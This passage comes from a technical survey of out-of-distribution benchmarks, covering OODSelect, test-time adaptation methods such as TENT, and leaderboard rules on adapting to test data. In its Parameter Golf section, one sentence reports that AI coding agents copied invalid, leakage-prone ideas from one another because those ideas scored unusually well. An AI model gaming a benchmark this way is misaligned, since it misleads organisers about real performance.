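*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that label noise combined with irrelevant features can also be enough to produce an inverse correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. In one of its experiments, larger training sets always raised ID accuracy, but they lowered OOD accuracy when labels were noisy. Miller and colleagues, by contrast, had found that more data raised both accuracies along the same line. Colored MNIST also depends on label noise, because without the 25% of flipped labels, shape would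 predict the label perfectly and colour would offer no advantage.

### OODSelect

A rising line over a whole test set can also hide examples on which better ID models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, search for such examples with a method called OODSelect:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the training domains and measure their ID accuracy.
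2. Record whether each model classifies each OOD example correctly.
3. Choose a subset size $S$, and look for the $S$ examples on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with ID accuracy.
4. Repeat the search for other sizes.

There are far too many subsets to try them all, so the method gives each example $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

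$$\text{corr}\big(a_{\text{ID}},\, a_{s}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

Here $a_{\text{ID}}$ lists the models' ID accuracies and $a_s$ their accuracies on the weighted examples, both after the probit transformation. The second term keeps the total weight close to $S$.

With enough examples to choose from, a search could find a subset whose correlation holds only for the models used to find it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore divide the models at random, using 60% for the search, 20% to choose the best configuration and the last 20% to report the correlation. The next table shows, for each dataset, the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. Pearson correlation measures how close the points are to a straight line. Spearman correlation uses only the models' ranks, so a few extreme models affect it less.

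| OOD data | Pearson, all examples | Size of subset | Pearson, subset | Spearman, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour patches, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumour patches, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
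| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

For the chest X-rays, 1,800 models were trained on four public collections to detect whether an image shows any abnormality, and the OOD images came from a fifth. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also plot this result with slightly different correlations, 0.86 for all images and −0.60 for the subset of 55,000. The table gives −0.46 for that subset, with a standard error of 0.14, so the two estimates are compatible. With 50,000 images, or 70% of the set, the correlation is −0.83.

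For PACS, the method found only 250 sketches, and even there the rank correlation is positive. It is also positive for hospital 5, so a few extreme models probably account for the negative Pearson correlation in both cases. The tumour results are not directly comparable with those of Teney and colleagues, because neither hospital's set matches the 85,054 patches of the official test hospital.

### Does a selected subset show a real failure?

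Testing on separate models shows that a subset is not a fluke of the models used to find it. Random subsets usually kept a clearly positive correlation, so using fewer examples does not explain the result either. Splitting the models at random could still put related networks, such as ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, on opposite sides. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues kept each family of networks on one side, the strength of the correlations changed, but the conclusions stayed the same.

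These controls cannot establish why better models do worse on the selected examples. Suppose 89% of the comments in a set are harmless and the rest are toxic. A program that never flags anything is right on 89% of all comments and on every harmless one. A better classifier that catches half the toxic comments and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones raises overall accuracy to 91.8%, but its accuracy on the harmless comments is lower, at 97%. A subset made up of the harmless comments would therefore show an inverse correlation without any spurious feature, and the same correlation would appear in new models from other families.

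Checking the label balance can rule out the simple explanation that the search just picked one class. It does so for the chest X-rays, where 39% of the selected images had no abnormality, compared with 38% of the full set. The CivilComments result needs the same check before it can count as evidence of a shortcut.

Wrong labels could have a similar effect, since a better model more often gives the true answer and is marked wrong. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues checked the examples that most models got wrong, and they describe the correlation there as near zero. But their figures include −0.44 for the 7,500 hardest X-rays and −0.51 for the 500 hardest patches from hospital 5, so difficulty or bad labels may explain part of the pattern. They also tested general vision-language models without training them on these datasets' ID images, and found positive correlations on the selected examples,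 including 0.94 for X-rays. This is more reassuring, because better vision-language models should have done worse on those examples too if most of the labels were wrong. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against reading the positive correlations as proof of robustness, because the models may have seen these public images before.

A person can also make sense of some subsets. In Terra Incognita, the excluded photographs include centred bobcats in daylight, like the training images, while the selected ones include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots. The selected X-rays more often carried the label "Pleural Other" (68% against 61%). But when Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues asked AI models to describe what set the selected images apart, the models gave inconsistent answers.

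A strong inverse correlation can also reflect a small loss in accuracy. Suppose one model scores 70% on the selected 77% of X-rays and 50% on the rest, while a model with higher ID accuracy scores 68% and 80%. The second model's overall accuracy is 70.8%, compared with 65.4% for the first, and most hospitals would prefer it. A benchmark that uses such subsets should therefore report how many percentage points models lose on them as ID accuracy rises. It should also test whether a recorded attribute can identify similar cases among new patients, because the method uses different models to find and test the subset, but the same images. The X-ray subset is good evidence that the average hides opposite trends in different groups of images, but weaker evidence that a spurious correlation causes them.

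### Benchmarks that mirror deployment

Stanford HAI reports a recommendation that domain generalisation researchers prioritise benchmarks without accuracy on the line. This is sensible for testing whether a method ignores shortcuts. But a benchmark that estimates accuracy at the next hospital should include the ways hospitals actually differ, whether or not those differences make a shortcut harmful. If colour will match the label 80% of the time in deployment, the user is better off with a model that relies on colour. Keeping only shifts that make shortcuts harmful would make shortcuts look more dangerous than they are.

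Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the view that a correlation which holds across the whole test set is not spurious, but answer that it can still harm people whose poor results are hidden in the average. The article from Stanford HAI gives an example. In one collection of X-rays, patients with a collapsed lung often had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. Suppose 80 of 100 such patients have a tube. A model that relies on the tube finds those 80, while a model that relies on the lung itself finds 70% of patients, with or without a tube. At a new hospital with the same practice, the tube model still finds more patients overall, 80 compared with 70. But it finds none of the 20 who haven't been treated yet, while the lung model finds 14 of them.

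A benchmark for diagnosis should give most weight to those 20 untreated patients, because the others already have a diagnosis. If someone has recorded which images show a tube, the designer can score the untreated patients as a separate group, and worst-group accuracy will reveal the shortcut even if the link between tubes and disease is the same at every hospital.

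## Test-time adaptation: what a model may learn from unlabelled test data

Most of the models described so far stayed fixed during testing. But a tumour detector used at a new hospital receives that hospital's slides, and even unlabelled slides show how the laboratory stains its tissue. Test-time adaptation uses such inputs to change the model or its internal statistics. A benchmark therefore has to state which test inputs may affect which predictions.

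### Five levels of permission

Suppose test inputs arrive in batches $B_1, \dots, B_T$, and a trained model has to classify an input $x$ from batch $B_t$. The table is ordered from least to most permissive.

| Permission | Test inputs that may affect the prediction for $x$ | Deployment it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | $x$ | A medical device whose approved software may not change |
| One input, then a reset | $x$, which may also change the model temporarily | A phone app that gets one photo from each user |
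| Batch statistics | All of $B_t$ | A laboratory that scans a tray of slides together |
| Updates along a stream | $B_1, \dots, B_t$ | A car driving through a sandstorm |
| Whole test set in advance | $B_1, \dots, B_T$ | An ecologist who classifies a season's photographs after collecting them all |

The first two levels use the same information and differ only in computation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes MEMO, which suits the second level. MEMO makes altered copies of an image and adjusts the network so that its average prediction over the copies is more confident. From the third level on, the model can give the same image a different label depending on which images arrive with it. At the last level, the model can use the last input when making its first prediction. This is realistic for the ecologist but not for the car, which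 must recognise pedestrians as it drives.

### Batch normalization with one feature

Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale each internal feature $z$:

$$z' = \gamma\,\frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the current batch, and the network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$. A frozen model uses a mean and standard deviation from the training data. The simplest form of adaptation replaces them with those of the test batch.

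Suppose a classifier uses one feature, which is −1 for cats and +1 for dogs, and labels everything above 0 a dog. In the test data, a new camera adds 2 to every value, so cats are at +1 and dogs at +3, and the frozen model labels everything a dog. A batch with equal numbers of cats and dogs has a mean of 2. Subtracting that mean returns cats to −1 and dogs to +1, and the classifier works again. A batch of only dogs has a mean of 3, so subtracting it puts every dog at 0, on the threshold. Dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ does not help, because it cannot move a value across 0.

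Real values vary around these points. With a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class, the accuracies are:

| Share of dogs in the batch | Frozen model | Recentred on the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.1% | 97.7% |
| 90% | 90.2% | 69.0% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 50.0% |

Recentring corrects for a change in the mix of classes as if the camera had changed. Whether this helps also depends on the metric. In the batch with 90% dogs, recentring lowers plain accuracy by 21 points. But the frozen model gets nearly every cat wrong, so recentring raises the average of the two class accuracies from 51% to 83%.

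A compromise is to mix the two sets of statistics. For a batch of $n$ images, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, use

$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{train}} + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{test}}$$

and the same weights for the variance. The number $N$ sets how much the training data count. With $N = 16$ and a batch of 16 dogs, the mixed mean in the example is 1.5, so the dogs land at +1.5 and the classifier gets them right. With a balanced batch of 16, however, the mixed mean is 1. The cats then land at 0, and about half of them are wrong. A smaller $N$ is a better compromise here. With $N = 5$ and the same spread within each class as in the table, accuracy is about 92% on the batch of dogs and 93% on the balanced batch. But the best value depends on the size of the shift and the mix of classes, which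 a user without labels does not know.

### New statistics on ImageNet-C

Schneider and colleagues tested this kind of adaptation on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption, such as blur, noise and snow, to 50,000 ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. Its usual score divides a model's error rates by those of AlexNet, an early image network, so that hard corruptions do not dominate:

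$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15} \sum_{c=1}^{15} \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{c,s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{c,s}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

Here $E_{c,s}$ is the error rate under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and a lower score is better. Replacing only the batch statistics lowered the score of ResNet-50, a widely used network, from 76.7% to 62.2%, and raised its accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%. The weights did not change, so the network's features must still have contained much of the information needed for correct predictions.

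Small batches were enough. Batches of eight gave 65.0%, and a single image gave 71.4% when its statistics were mixed with the training statistics. A single image helps because the layer averages each feature over many positions in the image.

Schneider and colleagues also adapted networks trained to withstand corruption. The table gives mCE for five models, and the last column shows the results with statistics adapted using at least 4,096 images.

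| Model | Frozen | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.7% | 62.2% |
| AugMix | 65.3% | 51.0% |
| ANT | 63.4% | 53.6% |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 53.6% | 45.4% |
| Assemble Net | 52.3% | 50.1% |

Adaptation changes the ranking of models. Assemble Net leads among the frozen models but falls 4.7 points behind DeepAugment + AugMix once both adapt, and AugMix also overtakes ANT. If a leaderboard does not state whether models may adapt, a model can rank higher only because it did. For example, an ordinary ResNet-50 with adapted statistics (62.2%, where lower is better) beats a frozen network trained with ANT (63.4%), yet ANT is ahead by 13.3 points when both are frozen and by 8.6 when both adapt.

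These gains depend on how ImageNet-C presents its images. Each batch contains a single corruption at a single severity, so the batching in effect identifies which test images belong to the same domain. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions together, adaptation reduced ResNet-50's error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%. The error rate also stayed above 99% on ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs chosen because such networks fail on them. On ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, it fell from 63.8% to 59.9%.

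Recomputing normalization statistics on test data also did little for networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, which may already have included similar conditions. On ImageNet-C, one such network's error fell only from 51.7% to 51.6%, and a larger network's error rose from 45.7% to 47.3%.

### TENT

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, go further and train part of the network on the test inputs. Without labels, they need another quantity to minimise, and choose the entropy of the predictions. If the model gives class $c$ the probability $p_c$, the entropy is

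$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

It is 0.67 for a 60–40 prediction between two classes and 0.20 for a 95–5 prediction, so reducing entropy makes the model more confident. Wang and colleagues chose it because confident predictions are more often correct. For each batch, TENT takes these steps:

1. Compute new batch statistics and use them to predict the labels.
2. Work out how small changes to the scales $\gamma$ and shifts $\beta$ would affect the average entropy of the predictions.
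3. Adjust $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to reduce the entropy, and leave all other weights alone.
4. Keep the adjusted values for the next batch.

Updating only the scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, limits how far the network can drift from its training. This matters because low entropy does not guarantee correct answers. For example, a model that labelled every image a dog with full confidence would have an entropy of zero.

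On ImageNet-C, TENT reduced the average error rate to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for new batch statistics alone. These are plain error rates, and the equivalent figure for Schneider and colleagues' frozen ResNet-50 is 60.8%, so roughly two thirds of the improvement over a frozen network comes from the new statistics. Wang and colleagues lowered the error by a further 1.7 points, to 42.3%, by letting the same method adapt to all the test data for a corruption before making its final predictions.

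TENT can also make a model worse. For a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and tested on photographs of house numbers (SVHN), one pass over the test data raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. With the datasets swapped, the error fell from 18.2% to 10.0%. When most predictions start out wrong, making them more confident can entrench the mistakes. According to the survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), adapting on high-entropy examples can hurt, and errors can accumulate over successive updates. A later method, EATA, therefore updates the model only on low-entropy examples.

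A benchmark should state separately whether a method may use the labelled training data while adapting. TENT does not, so it works even when a company distributes a model but keeps the training data private. On the shift from handwritten digits to house numbers, a method that trained on both the labelled source images and the unlabelled target images reached an error of 38.7%, less than half of TENT's. A table that lists both methods as using "no target labels" would not show that only one of them had access to the source images.

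### Should a leaderboard accept adapted scores?

Schneider and colleagues argue that scores for frozen models underestimate achievable performance in many applications, because the same shift often affects more than one image. A hospital's scanner affects all its images in a similar way, dirt on a factory camera stays from one product to the next, and a sandstorm affects consecutive frames. They propose that benchmarks report three scores, for a model that sees one image at a time, eight images, or the whole test set. They worry that benchmarks reporting only the first will steer research away from adaptation.

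Some organisers forbid adaptation altogether. In *Can I open the BatchNormalization when the model is evaluated*, a forum post for the 2022 NICO challenge on recognising objects in unfamiliar contexts, lilei (2022) asked whether a network could re-estimate its batch statistics during testing. The organisers refused because this would "inherently hack the test data distribution". They allowed layer normalization, provided it stayed frozen. Layer normalization computes its mean and variance within a single input, so it doesn't combine information across test images.

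The ban on test-time adaptation follows from what domain generalization is supposed to test. Yu and colleagues hold that an accurate evaluation requires information about the test data to be unavailable, and the mean of a test batch counts as such information. A score measured without adaptation also applies to the first image a model receives in a new place, when it has no earlier images from there to adapt to.

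A competitor can break a rule against test-time adaptation by accident. In common software, batch normalization uses statistics from the current batch in training mode and stored values in testing mode, so forgetting to switch to testing mode adapts the model to the test data. The rules in MillionTrees' *Submissions*, for a benchmark on finding trees in aerial images, bar batch statistics during evaluation to prevent this "unintended adaptation".

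MillionTrees follows the format of WILDS and separates standard from non-standard submissions. Non-standard submissions need only report at least three random seeds and avoid using the test set in any form for training or model selection. Standard submissions must also avoid all extra data, labelled or unlabelled, and may use the validation set only to choose hyperparameters. The restriction on the test set seems to exclude TENT from both categories, since TENT adjusts weights on test images. It is less clear whether computing new batch statistics counts as "training", so a competitor who wants to submit this as non-standard would have to ask.

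Limits on test-time adaptation are also hard to enforce. A frozen model gives the same predictions when the test images are shuffled or presented one at a time, so organisers who can run the model have a simple check. But MillionTrees collects prediction files instead of running the models, so its organisers cannot run this check from a submission alone.

The Temporal Graph Benchmark (TGB) tests models of networks that change over time, such as records of who traded with whom. Its *Rules for Leaderboard Submissions* allow test data to update a model's memory module, which stores past events, but prohibit using them for back-propagation, the procedure that adjusts weights. This suits a system that logs each trade as it happens but is retrained only occasionally.

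TGB permits more than TENT in one respect, because a model's memory can hold test labels as well as inputs. If the task is to predict the next trade, for example, each trade provides the label for an earlier prediction. Banning weight updates therefore does not by itself limit how much a model learns from the test data.

Schneider and colleagues' proposal and the NICO ban serve different purposes, and a benchmark can accommodate both by publishing frozen and adapted scores separately. With the adapted score, it should report the batch size and how the organisers group the images. Without these details, a reader cannot tell whether the test batches were balanced or dominated by one class, such as dogs, and so whether the score applies to a factory that makes one product for hours.

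### WILDS 2.0

A hospital might also send a developer unlabelled slides before the detector goes into use. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) allowed for this in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, which added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten WILDS datasets without changing the labelled data or metrics. Some of the new examples come from the training, validation or test domains, and others from extra domains with no labelled data. The tumour dataset, for instance, gained 600,030 unlabelled patches from the test hospital. None of the unlabelled examples are in the test set, so methods can learn about the hospital without seeing the patches used for scoring.

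The table compares ERM with four methods that use unlabelled data. DANN learns features that look alike in training and test data. Pseudo-labelling trains a model on its own confident predictions as it learns. Noisy Student first trains a model on the labelled data, then trains a new one on that model's predictions. SwAV pretrains the network on unlabelled images. All rows except the first use augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images.

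| Method | Tumour patches, accuracy | Satellite land use, worst region | Wildlife photographs, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no augmentation | 70.8% ± 7.2 | 33.7% ± 1.5 | 30.6 ± 1.1 |
| ERM | 82.0% ± 7.4 | 34.8% ± 1.5 | 32.2 ± 1.2 |
| DANN | 68.4% ± 9.2 | 34.6% ± 1.7 | 31.9 ± 1.4 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 67.7% ± 8.2 | 33.7% ± 0.2 | 30.3 ± 0.4 |
| Noisy Student | 86.7% ± 1.7 | 37.8% ± 0.6 | 32.1 ± 0.7 |
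| SwAV | 91.4% ± 2.0 | 36.3% ± 1.0 | 29.0 ± 2.0 |

The only clear gains were on the tumour and satellite datasets, where Noisy Student and SwAV beat ERM. On the tumour dataset, SwAV beat plain ERM by 20.6 points but ERM with augmentation by only 9.4. The other 11.2 points require no unlabelled data and probably come from random colour changes, which imitate differences in staining.

For the wildlife photographs, the unlabelled images came from extra cameras, not the test cameras, and no method improved on ERM. But using unlabelled data from the test domains did not guarantee an improvement either. On the wheat task, the unlabelled images included the test fields, yet pseudo-labelling scored 42.7% and ERM 50.5%. All the methods tried on the molecule and satellite-wealth tasks also scored below ERM, and none clearly beat it on the two text datasets.

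Sagawa and colleagues also trained ERM on the true labels of the "unlabelled" data where these existed. On the satellite task, this raised worst-region accuracy by 23.9 points, to 58.7%. Noisy Student gained 3.0 points from the same images without labels. The extra images therefore contained useful information, but these methods could not extract most of it without labels.

Sagawa and colleagues ask researchers who use unlabelled data to report their results on the main WILDS leaderboard, with a note on the kind of unlabelled data used. The note should also name the domains the data came from, because allowing a model to use slides from the test hospital is different from allowing it to use slides from another hospital.

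### Parameter Golf's rule for language models

When a language model predicts text, the next word of a test document is both the correct answer to one prediction and part of the input to the next, so training on "unlabelled" test text means training on the answers. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) describes a contest, run by OpenAI in spring 2026, that had to deal with this problem. Entrants trained a small language model in under ten minutes on eight GPUs, and the model and code together had to fit into 16 megabytes. The score was the average number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of unseen web text, so lower was better. The contest did not test distribution shift, since the training and test text came from the same collection, but its rule for handling this problem could also serve a benchmark that does.

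The rule allows a model to train on test text only after scoring it. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a valid entry that scored a chunk of a document, adapted only on chunks it had already scored, and reset itself at the start of each new document. If $c_i$ is the $i$-th chunk and $\theta_{i-1}$ are the weights after training on the chunks before it, the number of bits for a document is

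$$-\sum_i \log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(c_i \mid c_1, \dots, c_{i-1})$$

This is still a fair measure of compression, because someone decoding the document would already have the earlier chunks and could make the same updates before decoding the next one.

Suppose a document contains an invented name twice. The model's loss on the name is 20 bits the first time and, after an update, 5 bits the second time. The score-first rule counts 25 bits. If the model could go through the document again and only the second pass counted, the loss might be 5 bits each time, or 10 in total, because the model would already have trained on both occurrences.

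One entrant did something close to this. The model adapted to each document over several passes, scored all the chunks again on each pass, and counted only the last scores. Adaptation lowered its score from 1.1264 to 0.8186, according to the GitHub discussion of the entry, *Record* (2026). An organiser rejected the entry as "equivalent to training on test". *Non-Record Submission* (Christopher-Lee-McClendon, 2026) followed the rule and improved from 1.1611 to 1.1446. The two entries used different models, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. Still, the rejected gain of 0.308 is nearly twice the improvement in the best verified score over the entire contest, from 1.2244 to 1.058.

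The rule fixes the order of scoring and training but does not make that order easy to verify. OpenAI reproduced the record entries independently and reports that adaptation methods needed careful review. Most entrants worked with AI coding agents, some of which copied invalid ideas from one another because those ideas produced unusually good scores. Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded 48 of 1,478 scored entries from their analysis because they suspected leakage. All 48 had scores below 0.9.

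It also does not stop entrants from tuning on the test text. They had the data and the scoring program, so they could try many versions of a model and submit the best. The benefit of permitted adaptation is also hard to measure from the results. Entries with score-first training averaged 0.143 bits better than entries without it, but among the 429 strongest entries, those with it did slightly worse. Paudel and Sheshappanavar attribute most of the 0.143-bit gap to timing, since adaptation became popular when entries had already improved in other ways.

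ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles for AI systems, permits more adaptation than any level in the table above because models may learn from labelled test examples. Each puzzle comes with a few solved examples, and the model's task is to infer the rule from them and apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, report that training on these examples at test time produced the top contest scores in both 2024 and 2025. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the contest, allows no internet access during its 2026 evaluation, which excludes web retrieval and models that run on a company's servers. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) recommends that papers also fix and report how much training takes place before and during the test.

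Language models can adapt without changing their weights, because text in the prompt can serve as memory. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard test set-up for the benchmark's interactive tasks lets a model choose notes to carry forward through an environment. If a benchmark bans test-time training but leaves earlier test questions in the prompt, the model can still learn from them. The benchmark's rules must therefore cover notes, retrieved documents and earlier questions as well as weight updates, and specify when the model must discard them.

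## Test-time adaptation: tuning, data order and time budgets

Two benchmarks that let models adapt to unlabelled test images can still rank the same methods differently. TENT, which trains part of a network to make more confident predictions, needs a learning rate, and nobody can check whether the chosen rate works without labels. Its accuracy also depends on the order of the images and the time allowed for each batch.

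### TTAB and its three pitfalls

*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced TTAB, a benchmark that runs adaptation methods under common settings. Earlier researchers had adapted different networks to different shifts. Most methods had several hyperparameters, and researchers had rarely explained how they chose them.

The first pitfall is that these hyperparameters strongly affect accuracy and are very hard to choose. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, TENT reached 73.7% accuracy with a learning rate of 0.001 and five updates per batch. With a learning rate of 0.005, it reached 73.3% with one update per batch but only 33.7% with five, so the two settings have to be tuned together.

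Even tuning with true labels does not fully solve the problem of choosing settings. Zhao and colleagues used true labels to choose the best number of updates for each batch in turn, and accuracy on later batches suffered. The weights that work best for one batch can be a poor starting point for the next. A benchmark that reports oracle results, which are tuned with true labels, should therefore state whether it chose settings once for the whole stream or separately for each batch.

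The second pitfall is that the benefit of adaptation depends on the original network. Zhao and colleagues found that training with altered images, which usually helps under distribution shift, can make adaptation less effective. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) reports that on ImageNet-C, a network trained this way gained less from adaptation but still had a lower final error (mCE) than one with ordinary training, 41.7% against 50.5%.

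The third pitfall is that existing methods do badly on some shifts even with the best settings and a suitable network. These include label shifts and correlation shifts such as the one in Colored MNIST, where making a model more confident does not help if it relies on a misleading colour.

### Choosing settings without test labels

*Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2024) compares oracle selection with rules that need no test labels. It tests seven methods on five datasets: ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-V2, a version of DomainNet, and CIFAR-100-C, which applies the ImageNet-C corruptions to small images from 100 classes.

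TENT, EATA and SAR minimise entropy, and EATA and SAR also skip images that seem unreliable. AdaContrast, RMT and MEMO learn from altered copies of each image. LAME adjusts only the predictions and has nothing to tune. For the other methods, Cygert and colleagues searched eight combinations of learning rate and momentum (the share of each update carried over into the next). They tried eight further configurations for EATA and SAR to tune those methods' own hyperparameters.

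The table gives average accuracy over the five datasets for two of the methods. Without adaptation, the average is 44.2%.

| Selection rule | What it looks for | TENT | EATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | High accuracy on the original kind of data after adaptation | 46.7% | 47.3% |
| Another dataset | High accuracy on a different labelled benchmark | 48.0% | 46.2% |
| Entropy | Confident predictions | 16.4% | 13.5% |
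| Consistency | Similar predictions for altered copies of an image | 47.1% | 46.7% |
| Neighbourhood density | Tight clusters of images with similar predictions | 42.8% | 41.0% |
| 100 labels | High accuracy on 100 random test images | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| Oracle | High accuracy on the whole test set | 48.3% | 50.9% |

EATA ranks second of the seven methods under the oracle and TENT ranks sixth, yet TENT beats EATA under four of the five label-free rules, though by only 0.4 to 2.9 points. Under two of those rules, consistency and tuning on another dataset, EATA loses only because of ImageNet-C, where its accuracy varied widely between runs. Part of EATA's lead under the oracle may come from having twice as many configurations to choose from.

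The entropy rule reduced accuracy far more. On CIFAR-100-C, the unadapted network scored 53.6%. TENT scored 60.2% with the oracle's settings and 5.3% with the settings that gave the lowest entropy. Because TENT trains the network to lower entropy, the rule selects the run that lowered it most, whether or not the predictions stayed correct. A network that confidently puts every image in one class has the lowest possible entropy, but its accuracy is only 1% if the 100 classes are equally common.

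It is safer to select settings by a measure the method does not train for. On the same dataset, choosing settings by consistency gave 59.6% for TENT, which minimises entropy, but 38.0% for AdaContrast, which trains for consistency. Choosing AdaContrast's settings by neighbourhood density gave 64.4%, matching the oracle. If no labelled data of any kind are available, Cygert and colleagues therefore recommend consistency for methods that minimise entropy and neighbourhood density for methods that train for consistency.

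Tuning on a hundred labelled test images usually brought accuracy to within a percentage point of the oracle. The main advantage of using these labels was avoiding severe failures. Tuning on another dataset did at least as well in 17 of 30 comparisons, but on ImageNet-C it gave EATA an accuracy of only 14.6%, compared with 32.3% using the hundred labels and 18.0% for the unadapted network.

### Held-out corruptions and overlapping augmentations

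Tuning on other data goes back to Rusak and colleagues. They chose the learning rate and the number of passes over the data using four extra ImageNet-C corruptions that are not part of the test (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, saturation and spatter), then kept the same settings for the test corruptions and for other large datasets. Entropy minimisation tuned this way gave ResNet-50 an mCE of 51.6% on ImageNet-C, compared with 53.5% for TENT. Better tuning may not explain the whole gain, because they could also make several passes over the test images.

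ImageNet-C is an easy case for this kind of tuning, because its test corruptions also include noise and blur. The results on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions, are more persuasive. With settings chosen on the four corruptions, training on the network's own predicted labels reduced ResNet-50's error there from 63.8% to 54.1%. But on infographics, adaptation raised a much larger network's error from 77.9% to 94.3%. EATA's poor result on ImageNet-C is not direct evidence against the proposal, because Cygert and colleagues had tuned EATA on CIFAR-100-C.

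An adaptation method can also have an advantage when its augmentations resemble the test corruptions. AdaContrast, RMT and MEMO alter test images as they adapt, and Cygert and colleagues warn that some of these alterations were also used to create ImageNet-C and CIFAR-100-C. The consistency rule has a similar overlap because it checks predictions on copies with added noise and blur.

The overlap between AdaContrast's augmentations and the test corruptions is unlikely to explain all of its success. AdaContrast beat EATA by 2.0 points on CIFAR-100-C, but it also won by more than 3 points on ImageNet-V2, whose photographs have no artificial corruption. It lost to EATA on ImageNet-C. A benchmark can expose such overlap by requiring entrants to list their augmentations and by reporting accuracy for each corruption separately.

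### Batch size, stream length and resets

Cygert and colleagues used batches of ten images for their main results. When they raised the batch size to 128, TENT's accuracy with entropy-selected settings rose from 5.3% to 66.1% on CIFAR-100-C, close to the 67.6% it reached with oracle selection. This is probably because the same images then produce about 1,200 updates instead of 15,000, too few for the network to collapse at the learning rates tried. Batch size also changed the ranking of the six methods with settings to tune. Under oracle selection, AdaContrast came first with batches of ten and fifth with batches of 128.

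Settings that work on a short stream can fail on a longer one. Cygert and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100-C test data ten times and again used the settings that had done best on ImageNet-C. TENT's accuracy fell from 59.6% to 28.7%, although the oracle's settings still gave 60.4%. AdaContrast's accuracy fell from 64.4% to 49.5% even with the oracle's settings.

MEMO avoids this problem because it returns to the original weights after every image, so errors cannot build up. It was also the only method for which every label-free rule worked reasonably well. But it took 47 times as long as TENT on CIFAR-100-C.

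A benchmark can also reset the model each time the type of corruption changes, or never reset it. Resetting at each change reveals when a new shift begins, which a car driving into fog would have to detect on its own. Banning resets tests whether a method stays stable, but it also rules out a simple remedy that many users could apply.

### Protocols for continual streams

*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) surveys protocols in which a model adapts to a series of shifts without being reset. The most common protocol presents 15 corruptions in a fixed order, with an abrupt change between them and the same number of images for each (5,000 for ImageNet-C). Many researchers repeat the sequence ten times, for a total of 750,000 images on ImageNet-C. The fixed schedule makes results easy to reproduce, but real conditions seldom change so regularly.

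Newer protocols each relax part of this design. In some, one corruption fades gradually into the next, though the order stays predictable and only a small share of batches mix two corruptions. Practical test-time adaptation keeps the changing corruptions but fills each batch with images from a few classes, as happens when a car films a line of parked cars. Methods that rely on batch statistics do poorly on such batches, as in the all-dog example. In continual dynamic change, corruptions return at irregular intervals and last for varying lengths of time.

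The last two protocols both draw random proportions from a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter $\delta$. A smaller $\delta$ makes practical test-time adaptation harder because fewer classes dominate each batch, while a larger $\delta$ makes continual dynamic change harder because the corruptions switch more often. Readers therefore need to know which protocol was used to interpret a reported $\delta$.

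These details affect tuning as well as accuracy. Cygert and colleagues found that runs of similar classes widened the gap between some label-free rules and the oracle, most clearly for the consistency rule. Mixing domains in the test set also causes problems. On WILDS, Rusak and colleagues found that training on the model's own predictions helped with tumour patches, where all the test images come from one new hospital, but not with cell or satellite images, where the test set mixes domains.

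Maharana and colleagues recommend testing methods on the full range of protocols and on combinations of them, since real streams can have features of several protocols at once. This makes sense for a general-purpose method, but a benchmark for a laboratory that scans one tray of slides at a time needs only streams that resemble those trays.

### A stream that does not wait

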